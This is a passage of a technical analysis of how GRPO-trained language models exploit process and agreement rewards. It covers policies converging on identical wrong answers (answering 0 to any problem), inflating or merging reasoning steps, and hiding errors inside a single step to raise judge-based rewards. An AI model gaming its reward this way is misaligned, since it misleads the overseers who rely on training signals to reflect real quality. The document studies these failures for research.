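Another way to train without an answer key is to reward agreement among the policy's own answers. The program treats the most common answer in a group as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. This can work well in the short term. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, it reached 63.6% on MATH-500, the same as with the ground-truth reward. But by the end of the agreement run in the ScalePRM study, the policy was giving identical wrong answers.

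Padding doesn't help here, because only the final answer counts. The policy gains by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. If 10 of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer, each gets an advantage of +0.77, and the other six get −1.29 each, including any that are correct. Once all 16 agree, the reward no longer changes the policy.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues published an extreme case from Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science problems. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and, in another problem, correctly derived τ₀/k as the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times, it then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. Like the matrix exercise in the Aya response, the answer 0 works for any problem.

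In their experiments, rewarding agreement improved only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They argue that rewarding either confidence or agreement strengthens the preferences the model already has, which helps when the answers it prefers are mostly right and does harm when they are mostly wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tested, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the details of the training set-up.

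But the starting model can't be the only factor. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor on the MATH training problems and saw steady improvement, from 43.6% to 47.6% on their mathematics test. Lu and colleagues used the same method, model and training set, and accuracy fell to zero. The system prompt may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues expect it to have an especially strong influence because it is the only signal the policy receives beyond its own confidence, but they did not test its effect separately.

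## Step inflation when the share of correct steps is rewarded

With the format check on, the policy could no longer gain by adding a solved problem after its answer. But when the verdict is the whole reward, a solution that goes wrong on its last line earns no more than one that goes wrong on its first. Rahman and colleagues tried to give partial credit by including the judge's step marks in the reward:

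r = f × (0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y)

Here f is 1 if the response passes the format check and 0 if it fails, n is the number of steps, k is the number of steps the judge marks correct, and y is the verdict. A solution with ten correct steps and a Yes verdict gets a reward of 1, while one with nine correct steps out of ten and a No verdict gets 0.36.

The weights look safe because, among responses that pass the format check, a solution judged No scores at most 0.4 and one judged Yes scores at least 0.6. High step scores therefore cannot lift a rejected solution above an approved one.

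Partial credit also gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from when every solution in a group gets the same verdict. *SEVA* (2026), which trained a model to check whether sources support a claim, used a reward with several components for this reason. Format errors, at a rate of about 28%, were enough to keep the rewards varying, so the variation that keeps training going may have little to do with the quality of the work.

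### From 19 steps to 39

During training with the new reward, the average reward and the average number of steps per solution rose together. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. The format check didn't prevent it, because it sets no limit on the number of steps.

Of the four ways of using PRM-CoT as the judge that were compared, rewarding the share of correct steps led to the lowest accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets. Rewarding the verdict alone led to an average accuracy of 41.13%, and the two other designs that used the step marks led to 41.19% and 44.0%.

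In the published example, the problem is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. These numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, so it is either 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

The policy solved this problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 at update 270. The early solution converts each of the two numbers in one step, while the later one spends nine steps on the conversions. The first three state that 17 is a number in base b, that 97 is another, and that both need converting. Each number then takes three more steps, which introduce it, write it out as a product plus 7, and remove the multiplication sign. Near the end, the early solution adds 21 and 49 in one step, while the later one introduces the addition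 in one step and carries it out in the next.

The early solution is not very concise either. It states the same divisibility condition in two consecutive steps and includes the line "Answer: 70" as a step. The policy may have learned some of this style during fine-tuning or the first 80 updates.

Both solutions reach the right answer, so the example illustrates the style but doesn't show that it earned more reward on this problem. If the judge marked every step of both solutions correct, each received a reward of 1.0. The longer solution may have scored lower, because its 29th step wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16. The solution discards the resulting base, 7, two steps later, but if the judge marked the 29th step wrong, the share of correct steps would be 38/39 and the reward, with a Yes, would be 0.99.

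### When an extra step pays

If the judge marks w of a solution's n steps incorrect, the share of correct steps is 1 − w/n. Splitting a correct step in two increases n but not w, so the share goes up. With one wrong step in 10, the share is 0.90 and contributes 0.36 to the reward. With one in 20, the share is 0.95 and contributes 0.38. Doubling again to 40 steps adds only 0.01 to the reward. If the judge finds no wrong steps, the share is already 1 and splitting steps doesn't raise it.

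The reward also depends on which steps the policy splits. Rahman and colleagues included a worked example about compound interest in the prompt they used to produce the judges' training data. The student's solution has six steps. The first three correctly state the formula, insert the numbers and rearrange. The fourth miscalculates a power, and the example marks it and the next two steps incorrect because they carry the error forward. Under the step-share reward, this solution would get 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.20 with a No verdict. Splitting each of the first three steps in two would raise that to 0.27, but splitting each of the last three would lower it to 0.13.

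If a policy can't predict where its errors will occur, the safest place for it to add extra steps is therefore the start of a solution, where it mostly restates the problem. The nine conversion steps in the base problem come at the start, though one example can't establish a pattern.

Wrong steps are common enough for the incentive to matter. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark the steps in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The judge found at least one wrong step in 591 of the 609 solutions with wrong answers, and in 194 of the 388 with right answers. The 591 solutions averaged about five steps, roughly half of them wrong. Doubling the number of steps in such a solution without adding errors would raise its share of correct steps from 0.5 to 0.75 and its reward by 0.10, five times the gain in the example with one wrong step. The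 ScalePRM policy writes shorter steps and has a different judge, so its figures may differ.

A similar incentive appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where the model in training was a judge that wrote critiques. At first, its reward included recall, the share of the points in human critiques that the model's critiques also covered. Extra critiques could raise recall but never lower it, so the model learned to write far too many, and its benchmark results fell as the reward rose. An extra step, by contrast, can lower the share of correct steps if the judge marks it incorrect, but a step that only restates the problem carries little risk.

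### How GRPO magnifies a gain of 0.02

A gain of 0.02 is small compared with the 0.6 for a Yes, but its effect depends on how much the other rewards in the group differ, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantage of a rejected solution with one wrong step before and after the policy lengthens it from 10 steps to 20.

| Rewards of the other 15 solutions | Advantage with 10 steps (reward 0.36) | Advantage with 20 steps (reward 0.38) |
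|---|---|---|
| All 0.36 | 0 | +3.87 |
| One 1.0, fourteen 0.36 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Eight 1.0, seven 0.36 | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| All 1.0 | −3.87 | −3.87 |

In the first row, the mean is 0.36125 and the standard deviation is about 0.00484:

(0.38 − 0.36125) / 0.00484 ≈ 3.87

This is the largest advantage possible in a group of 16, and it equals the advantage of the one appended response that got a reward of 1 when the other fifteen got 0. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on how many solutions have each value, not on the gap between the two values.

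A single Yes elsewhere in the group almost removes the effect, so the extra 10 steps raise the advantage by only 0.12. With half the group approved, they raise it by about 0.06. A response that fails the format check and gets 0 also widens the spread of rewards and weakens the incentive. When all the other solutions score 1.0, the extra steps make no difference.

Step inflation is therefore rewarded most when the judge marks some steps incorrect and gives nearly every solution in the group the same verdict. This happens mainly on very hard problems. If each solution has a 5% chance of a Yes, all 16 get a No in 44% of groups. With a 10% chance this falls to 19%, and with a 20% chance to 3%. Splitting steps can also be rewarded when every solution gets a Yes, but only if the judge marked steps incorrect in solutions it approved.

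The incentive to add steps doesn't weaken as solutions get longer, even though each extra step adds less to the reward. Once the other 15 solutions have 20 steps and a reward of 0.38, a solution with 40 steps and a reward of 0.39 again gets an advantage of 3.87. The main limit is the maximum response length, because a response that is cut off before its answer fails the format check.

In real groups, the rewards would rarely tie like this, because solutions contain different numbers of errors. The share of correct steps also favours solutions with fewer errors, as Rahman and colleagues intended. But the policy may lack the skill to avoid an error on a problem it can't solve, whereas it can split steps on any problem.

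Experiments with a different bonus support this account of GRPO. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models on simulated household tasks, with a large reward for success and a small bonus for how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same success reward. Wang proves that if the bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight. The bonus had much the same effect at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 1% or below each time. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

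By the same reasoning, cutting the weight on the step share from 0.4 to 0.04 wouldn't help when the judge rejects the whole group. With fifteen rewards of 0.036 and one of 0.038, the solution with the highest reward still gets an advantage of 3.87. The smaller weight would help in the group with eight approved solutions, where the extra steps would add less than 0.01 to the advantage instead of 0.06.

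Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the differences between rewards at their original size. The inflated solution in the first row would have an advantage of about 0.019, compared with 0.94 for a lone reward of 1 among fifteen 0s. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as what distinguishes GRPO from closely related methods. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, but made little difference when they were sparse and accurate. The share of correct steps is closer to a noisy, continuous reward, since it takes many values and includes the judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues kept the division in all their reward designs, so their results don't show how much it contributed to step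 inflation.

### Whether finer steps help

The policy might add steps because they improve its work, rather than as padding. Writing out each operation might help it avoid mistakes, and shorter steps might be easier for the judge to check.

The step-share reward led to lower accuracy than the verdict alone, with the same judge, policy and format check. If the additional steps helped the policy reason, the benefit was too small to make up for whatever else the reward changed. The comparison doesn't prove that the additional steps did harm, because the step share also gives credit to failed solutions and changes which solutions training favours. Either could lower accuracy even if the step count stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues also don't describe a collapse like the one in the appending runs.

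The rising reward isn't conclusive either. If a rejected solution has one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 adds only about 0.01 to its reward, and with three wrong steps it adds about 0.03. A larger rise would require more Yes verdicts, more lenient marks or solutions with many errors. Plotting the share of correct steps and the verdict separately would show which was rising. Step counts from the verdict-only run would also help, but Rahman and colleagues plot them only for the designs that use step marks. One of those designs drove the policy towards single-step solutions, so GRPO doesn't lengthen solutions under every reward.

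Some evidence suggests that a reward for more steps can be harmless. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy trained with a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 grade-school problems, its correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and its incorrect ones 5.51. The correct responses also had a higher proportion of lines containing arithmetic (0.63 compared with 0.51), which simple padding would not produce. But that bonus stops growing at three lines, whereas the share of correct steps can keep rising with every additional step. Counting arithmetic lines would also be a useful test of the ScalePRM solutions, where several of the added steps contain no calculation.

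It is also unclear whether shorter steps help the judge. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues note that the field has no principled way to decide where a step begins and ends, and that a judge may penalise valid reasoning because it was split at an awkward point. Splitting could therefore change the marks even when the mathematics stays the same. To test this, researchers could merge neighbouring steps in the long solutions without changing the words, then have the judge mark them again. If the judge found the same errors in both versions, the extra splitting would have raised the share of correct steps without making the judge better at finding errors. Rahman and colleagues also tested a design with no step-share term, and found that PRM-CoT struggled to assess long solutions and marked few steps incorrect. This suggests that longer solutions are harder to check.

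*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same behaviour when a classifier scored each step and the average score was added to a ground-truth reward. The policy learned to write verbose, repetitive steps, and its responses grew uncontrollably. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 37.2% when GRPO used the ground-truth reward alone. Step inflation can therefore occur without a generative judge, even when the reward includes a ground-truth reward. An average can be inflated like a share, because adding steps that score above the current average raises it.

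Outcomes can be much worse when the reward includes no separate verdict or answer check. In *PAPO* (2026), a judge's score for the quality of the whole solution was the only reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. Responses then became much longer while accuracy stagnated, and after update 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. The 0.6 weight on the verdict may have protected the ScalePRM policy from a similar collapse, because on problems the policy sometimes solves, a Yes verdict still affects the reward far more than the number of steps does.

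*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) provides some support for both readings. The researchers trained a video-editing agent with a reward for the finished edit plus a fixed-weight process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome was rewarded. In another run, the researchers reduced the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the agent then averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 with the outcome reward alone. It also reasoned at greater length than the agent trained with the fixed weight, even though it no longer earned extra reward for doing so.

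## Step growth when only matching steps are updated

The step-share reward encouraged splitting because it included the step marks. Rahman and colleagues also tried a design called Selective Advantage, in which the reward is the judge's verdict, with the format check on. Training uses the step marks only to choose which parts of a solution to change, so an extra step adds nothing to the reward. Yet without a step penalty, the number of steps grew throughout training, more dramatically than under the step-share reward.

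### How the selection works

Under the plain verdict reward, every token in solution i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. Selective Advantage instead gives the tokens in step j

Aᵢ, if Aᵢ ≥ 0 and cⱼ = correct

Aᵢ, if Aᵢ < 0 and cⱼ = incorrect

0, otherwise

where cⱼ is the judge's mark for step j. Training therefore reinforces the correct steps of above-average solutions, discourages the incorrect steps of below-average ones, and leaves all other steps alone.

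Selective Advantage aims to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions and rewarding mistakes in successful ones. The compound-interest solution from the judge's prompt has three correct steps followed by three incorrect ones. With an advantage of −1, training on the plain verdict would discourage all six steps, while Selective Advantage would discourage only the last three. In the 39-step solution to the base problem, one step wrongly lists 14. If the judge marked that step incorrect but approved the solution, the step would get an advantage of zero and training would reinforce only the other 38.

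### The best accuracy of the four designs

Selective Advantage reached an average accuracy of 44.0% on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, compared with 41.13% for the plain verdict. The lead is fairly small, because each AIME problem is worth about 1.1 points in this average and a difference of two or three problems would produce it. The figures also depend on how the researchers measure accuracy. In their final evaluation, which used one answer per problem and didn't include Selective Advantage, the plain-verdict policy averaged 45.1% on the same three tests.

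It is also unclear whether the 44.0% run used a step penalty. Rahman and colleagues write that steps grew "without step penalties", which suggests that they also tried the design with one. But their formula contains no penalty, and they don't give its size, say which runs used it, or link to code that would show whether this run did.

Their training curves offer a weak clue. In a comparison of the designs, they single out the step-share run for its steadily rising reward. Elsewhere, they say the reward also rose throughout training under Selective Advantage without a penalty. The comparison may have used a different Selective Advantage run, one with a penalty, or the reward may have risen more slowly than in the step-share run.

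The interpretation of the step growth depends on whether the 44.0% run had a penalty. If it didn't, the longest solutions came with the best accuracy, and the growth wouldn't be reward hacking in the strict sense of raising the proxy while lowering the true objective. If it did, the accuracy of the design without a penalty is unknown.

### Few marked errors in long solutions

Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth to PRM-CoT marking few errors in long solutions. They argue that most steps then keep their advantage, so the selection has little effect.

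This holds only for successful solutions. A step in a failed solution keeps its advantage only if the judge marks it incorrect, so when the judge marks few errors, nearly every step gets an advantage of zero.

| Steps | Marked incorrect | Successful solution: steps reinforced | Failed solution: steps discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 40 | 2 | 95% | 5% |
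| 40 | 8 | 80% | 20% |

If the judge marks two errors, a 10-step failure is penalised on a fifth of its steps and a 40-step failure on a twentieth. This depends on the judge, as the last row shows. If the number of marked errors grew in proportion to the number of steps, the penalised fraction would be the same for long and short failures.

This asymmetry is an inference from the formula, and Rahman and colleagues don't discuss it. It would give the policy a reason to add steps, which their explanation does not. If the selection merely stopped working, the design would revert to the plain verdict reward, whose formula doesn't favour extra steps. But if failed solutions with many steps avoid most of the penalty, training suppresses them less than failed solutions with few steps. Successful solutions that contain marked errors add a weaker incentive in the same direction, since training reinforces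 95% of the steps instead of 80%.

The asymmetry could also weaken the format check. Responses cut off before their answer get zero reward, which should normally discourage very long solutions. But under Selective Advantage, the resulting negative advantage applies only to steps that the judge marks incorrect. If the code follows the printed formula, a response cut off after 60 correct steps gets no penalty on any of them.

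PRM-CoT could also encourage longer solutions if missing the errors in them makes it more likely to write Yes. Extra steps would then raise the reward even though the formula doesn't count them. This would explain why the reward and the step count rose together, but the policy may instead have been getting better at mathematics while its solutions grew longer for some other reason.

### GRPO's weaker penalty on long failures

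The growth may have little to do with step marks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO itself favours long failures, because its formula averages over the tokens of each response. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −1/400 in a 400-token failure, but only −1/1,600 in a 1,600-token failure. Among successes, the tokens of shorter responses are reinforced more strongly. The policy therefore learns to give short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues note that the same analysis applies to process rewards.

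"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH training problems with a ground-truth reward. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward was rising more slowly. The paper's modified version, Dr. GRPO, limited this growth and produced much shorter incorrect responses on the test problems. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much each removal contributed.

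Later papers disagree about how much this effect matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's per-response average. But incorrect responses may be longer because hard problems take more work. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but considers its impact in GRPO fairly small, because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses generally balance.

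Selective Advantage upsets that balance. Suppose that the successes in a group contain no marked errors, each failure contains two, and all steps are equally long. With 10-step solutions, the total push towards the successes under the per-response average is five times the push away from the failures, rising to 20 times with 40-step solutions. The policy learns almost entirely from its successes, and among successes GRPO's length effect favours short responses.

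*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that training only on successes should favour shorter responses and training only on failures longer ones. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a policy trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, which gives this argument some experimental support.

These results make GRPO's averaging a less convincing explanation for growth under Selective Advantage, since the selection removes most of the penalty through which the averaging would lengthen responses. They also weaken the explanation based on the asymmetry, because a lighter penalty on long failures matters less when failures contribute so little to training. They don't weaken the explanation based on the small advantage for successes with many steps, or the possibility that the judge approves more long solutions.

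The ScalePRM runs may not have divided by response length, because the code in the verl library may not match the printed objective. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues listed verl among libraries whose code for proximal policy optimisation divided by response length. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the library's default as a single average over all tokens in the group. The default may have changed in between, and Rahman and colleagues don't say which setting they used.

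A single average affects length differently. It gives every token the same weight, so a long failure gets a larger total penalty than a short one. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of the ScalePRM policy. Like the ScalePRM runs, theirs used verl and 16 responses per problem. Failures were systematically longer than successes, so the single average gave failures disproportionate weight. If the ScalePRM runs used a single average, the effect that Liu and colleagues describe was absent.

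The asymmetry could persist in either case, depending on how the extra steps arise. The table compares three failed solutions, each with two steps marked incorrect.

| Failed solution | Total tokens | Tokens in marked steps | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 40 tokens | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 40 steps of 10 tokens | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 40 steps of 40 tokens | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |

With a per-response average, the total penalty is proportional to the share in the last column. Splitting the same text into more steps and adding new text therefore both cut the penalty to a quarter. With a single average, the penalty depends on the number of tokens in the marked steps, so splitting still cuts it to a quarter, but adding text leaves it roughly unchanged.

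Part of that reduction is intended. If finer steps isolate a mistake in 10 tokens instead of 40, training doesn't penalize the correct text around it. But the policy could still learn to split steps for this reason, whether or not splitting improves its mathematics.

Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to averaging. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe growth under both learned and ground-truth rewards. They attribute the growth under learned rewards to reward models that favour verbose answers, and the growth under ground-truth rewards to policies that write much more for a slightly better chance of being right. The GRPO objective in the paper doesn't divide by response length.

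In their experiments, a model trained with standard GRPO averaged 12,885 tokens per response on AIME 2024 and scored 41.0. Scaling down the reward for longer responses cut the average to 8,760 tokens and raised the score to 44.0, so much of the extra length was unnecessary. The ScalePRM policy might likewise have started writing more because it helped a little, and then written more than it needed to.

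### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Token counts from the existing runs could rule out GRPO's length effect as the cause of the step growth. That effect depends on the number of tokens, not on step tags. If the number of steps rose while responses stayed about the same length in tokens, the policy was dividing its work into smaller steps, which the length effect can't explain. Rahman and colleagues report the step counts but not the corresponding token counts.

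If both rose, new runs would be needed. The clearest comparison would be among four policies trained without a step penalty, using either the plain verdict or Selective Advantage, each with and without division by response length. If solutions grew under both designs but only with the division, GRPO's averaging would be the likely cause. If they grew only under Selective Advantage, whether or not the division was used, the selection would be the cause.

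The verl library supports this experiment. Its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three settings that turn GRPO into Dr. GRPO. One replaces division by response length with division by a constant, one turns off the KL penalty in the loss, and one turns off division by the standard deviation. The experiment should change only the first, because the other two could also affect solution length.

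A fifth run could test the asymmetry directly by applying the selection only to successful solutions and penalising every step of failed ones. If the step count stopped growing, the missing penalty on long failures would probably be the cause. Otherwise, the researchers could check the judge's verdicts next. Because the ground-truth runs used known answers, they could collect wrong solutions to each problem, sort them by number of steps, and see whether PRM-CoT approves the longer ones more often. Comparing solutions to the same problem would keep difficulty from distorting the result.

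## Step reduction: a whole solution in one step

The step-share reward and Selective Advantage both led to solutions with more steps, but a fourth design, which Rahman and colleagues call Global Step-Reward, led to fewer. Without a step penalty, the policy ended up putting each solution inside a single pair of step tags. The design comes from *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training a policy and its judge together. The original version of the design had no reported collapse.

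### The step reward in RL Tango

Zha and colleagues wanted to avoid a fixed judge, which a changing policy can learn to exploit. They alternate between training the policy (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and the judge (Qwen2.5-7B), updating the judge once for every three policy updates. The judge receives a reward when its final verdict agrees with the answer key, and a smaller one for following the required format. Its marks for individual steps have no answer key, so they improve only as a by-product of this training.

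The policy receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, as under the ground-truth reward, plus a reward for each step. After 200 policy updates, it averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone.

In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the judge marks it correct and −1/K if not. Without the division by K, ten correct steps would earn 10 and one correct step would earn 1, so the policy could gain by writing more steps. Zha and colleagues divide by K to "remove policy's bias toward step length" and let the policy choose a number of steps that suits the problem.

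One published example has 17 steps and reaches 1,000 instead of the correct answer, 901. The judge marked the first ten steps correct and the last seven incorrect, so each correct step earned about 0.059 and each incorrect step about −0.059. The rewards add up to 3/17, or about 0.18, from the first step onwards and −7/17, or about −0.41, from the eleventh step onwards.

Before adding the rewards up, the program normalises them. It pools the step rewards of every solution in the group, then subtracts the pooled mean μ from each one and divides by the pooled standard deviation σ. A token in step k gets the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end:

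step advantage in step k = Σⱼ₌ₖ…K (cⱼ/K − μ) / σ

Here cⱼ is +1 or −1, depending on the judge's mark for step j. The final advantage blends this with the usual GRPO advantage for the whole answer:

A = (1 − α) × A(answer) + α × A(step)

### The collapse to one step

Rahman and colleagues kept the step formula but set α to 0.2 throughout, replaced the answer key with PRM-CoT's verdict and didn't update the judge. After an initial period of training without a step penalty, solutions shrank to one tagged step.

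The format check allowed this because it sets no minimum number of steps. In the printed formula, the check also applies only to the verdict, so a response that fails it can still earn step rewards.

Even when a single pair of tags enclosed the whole solution, the PRM-CoT judge divided it into its own steps and typically marked the first one correct.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the division by K. A solution with one correct step earns 1/1 = 1.0 for that step, whereas each step of a longer solution earns less. But the total reward is the same, since ten correct steps earn 0.1 each, which adds up to 1.

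The policy chooses between ending its first step and continuing it while still writing that step, so its choice depends on the total reward ahead. If the judge marks everything correct, that total is 1 either way. Dilution therefore gives the policy no reason to prefer a single step, and the preference must come from what the program subtracts.

### How the baseline penalises steps

The program subtracts the pooled mean once for every step, so a ten-step solution loses it ten times and a one-step solution loses it once. If c̄ is the average of a solution's marks, the advantage of every token in its first step is

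(c̄ − Kμ) / σ

The table shows this for four solutions in the same group, with 1, 4, 5 and 10 steps. If the judge marks every step correct, the pool has 20 rewards that add up to 4. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.194.

| Steps | Reward per step | Total reward | Total subtracted | First-step advantage | First-step advantage if every mark were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
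| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.2 | +4.1 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.0 | −5.2 | +5.2 |

All four solutions are fully correct, but training reinforces the opening of the shortest and discourages the opening of the longest. If all four verdicts are Yes, the verdict part of the advantage is zero, so the advantage comes entirely from the step part. With a weight of 0.2 on the step part, the first step of the ten-step solution gets an advantage of −1.03, about the same as a wrong answer gets under the plain verdict reward when half the group is right.

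The effect weakens over the course of a solution because fewer subtractions remain. In the ten-step solution, the advantage rises from −5.2 in the first step to −0.5 in the last. The one-step solution has no later steps, so its whole text gets an advantage of +4.1.

The last column shows that whether training favours fewer or more steps depends on the sign of the pooled mean. When most marks are incorrect, the mean is negative, so subtracting it adds a positive amount for every step, and training favours the longest of four worthless solutions. The pooled mean equals the average of c̄ across the group divided by the average number of steps. It is positive when the typical solution has more correct steps than incorrect ones.

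This was probably the usual case when Rahman and colleagues trained their policy. The policy could already solve most MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning, and even a failed solution often begins with several correct steps. A judge that misses errors raises the mean further.

The bias comes from combining the division by K with the pooled mean. The division makes each step's reward depend on the number of steps, but the baseline subtracts the same amount from every step. Without the division, four fully correct solutions would have identical step rewards, and subtracting the mean would leave zero everywhere. If the program kept the division but compared each solution's total reward with the group's average total, the result would also be zero, because all four totals are 1.

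### Small reductions in step count

The policy can go from 20 steps to one gradually. In a group of fully correct solutions, the pooled mean is 1 divided by the average number of steps, so any solution with fewer steps than average gets a positive first-step advantage. As the policy shifts towards those solutions, the average falls, so a solution with 12 steps may be shorter than average early in training and longer than average later. This pressure towards fewer steps is absent only when every solution in the group has the same number of steps.

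The advantages can also be much larger than those from a verdict. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, and fifteen have 20 steps while the other has 10. The step rewards are nearly identical, so their standard deviation is tiny. The program adds up the shorter solution's ten normalised rewards, which gives its first step an advantage of 54.8. After weighting by 0.2, this is 11.0, compared with 3.1 for the only Yes in a group of 16 after weighting by 0.8. Clipping in the training objective limits the effect of such a large advantage on a single update, but doesn't change the update's direction.

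The effect is smaller when the judge marks some steps incorrect, because the rewards are then more spread out. If the judge marks a tenth of the steps incorrect in each of these solutions, the shorter one's first-step advantage falls to 12.0, or 2.4 after weighting, which is still most of what a lone Yes would give.

Reducing the number of steps can raise a solution's first-step advantage more than correcting a mistake. In a group where solutions have 20 steps and one marked error each, the pooled mean is 0.045. Before the division by σ, correcting the error would raise the advantage by 0.1, while leaving the error in place and merging correct steps until 17 remain would raise the advantage by about 0.12. The policy may be unable to correct the error, but it can always merge steps by leaving out some tags.

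### Hiding errors inside one step

Rahman and colleagues' explanation works better for solutions with errors. The compound-interest solution in the judge's prompt has three correct steps and three incorrect ones, so its step rewards add up to 0. Suppose the policy puts the same text in one pair of tags, and the judge marks the first part correct. If the program uses that mark for the whole tagged step, the total rises to 1 and the three errors are no longer penalized.

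Suppose a group has four rejected solutions. Three have six steps like this one, and the fourth has a single step marked correct. The pooled mean is 1/19 and the standard deviation is about 0.276. The one-step solution gets an advantage of +3.4, and the first steps of the others get −1.1. Since all four verdicts are No, the step part alone determines the update, so training reinforces a wrong solution for having one step.

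The result would reverse if a stricter judge marked the single step incorrect because of the errors inside it. The one-step solution would then get −3.4 and the others +1.1. Training therefore rewards packing a wrong solution into one step only if the judge overlooks the errors. A better judge would remove that incentive, but not the incentive to pack a correct solution into one step, which exists even with a perfect judge.

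The first part of a solution is the easiest to get right, because it often only restates the problem or names a formula. If the score for this part counts as the score for the whole solution, the step reward barely reflects whether the mathematics that follows is correct.

Once every solution is a single step marked correct, all the step rewards in a group are equal and the step part of the advantage is zero. Only the verdict part remains, at 0.8 of its usual size. This would explain why Global Step-Reward had almost the same accuracy (41.19%) as the plain verdict reward (41.13%). However, as with Selective Advantage, the reported accuracy may come from a run with a step penalty, in which case the accuracy of the collapsed policy is unknown.

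Step reduction is therefore less clearly reward hacking than solution appending, which drove accuracy to nearly zero. The policy learned to raise its reward by changing where it placed tags, which made the step marks useless for locating errors. But there is no clear evidence that it became worse at mathematics.

### The same bias with a classifier as judge

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced one-step solutions to the baseline about eight months before Rahman and colleagues published their study. The judge in *Stop Summation* was a classifier that gave each step a numerical score, and a new step began wherever the policy left a blank line. Under one version of the advantage formula, the policy learned to write a single, very long step.

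That version subtracts a baseline b at every step. For response i in a group of M, and leaving aside discounting and the separate term for the answer key, the formula is

step-level version: Aᵢ(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖ…Kᵢ (rᵢⱼ − b)

b = (1/(M − 1)) × Σ over the other responses of (total step reward / number of steps)

Here rᵢⱼ is the reward for step j. Cheng and colleagues first transform these rewards so that the lowest score in a response counts most. The baseline b is the average reward per step in the other responses. For the first step, the formula reduces to the response's total reward minus Kᵢ × b, which has the same form as c̄ − Kμ. For example, with b = 0.1 and a total reward of 0.8, a two-step response would get 0.6 and an eight-step response would get 0.

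Cheng and colleagues explain that when two responses have equal total rewards, the baseline penalises the one with more steps more heavily. As with Global Step-Reward, this holds only when the baseline is positive. A negative baseline would favour more steps, but they don't discuss that case.

Their replacement subtracts the baseline once per token instead of once per remaining step:

token-level version: Aᵢ(t) = Gᵢ(t) − B

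B = (1/((M − 1) × N)) × Σ over the other responses of Σₜ G(t)

G(t) is the sum of the rewards from token t to the end of a response, and N is the maximum response length, which was 8,192 tokens in the experiments. B comes entirely from the other responses, so merging steps within a response can't reduce the amount subtracted. Dividing by the fixed N instead of the actual length is meant to avoid a separate length bias.

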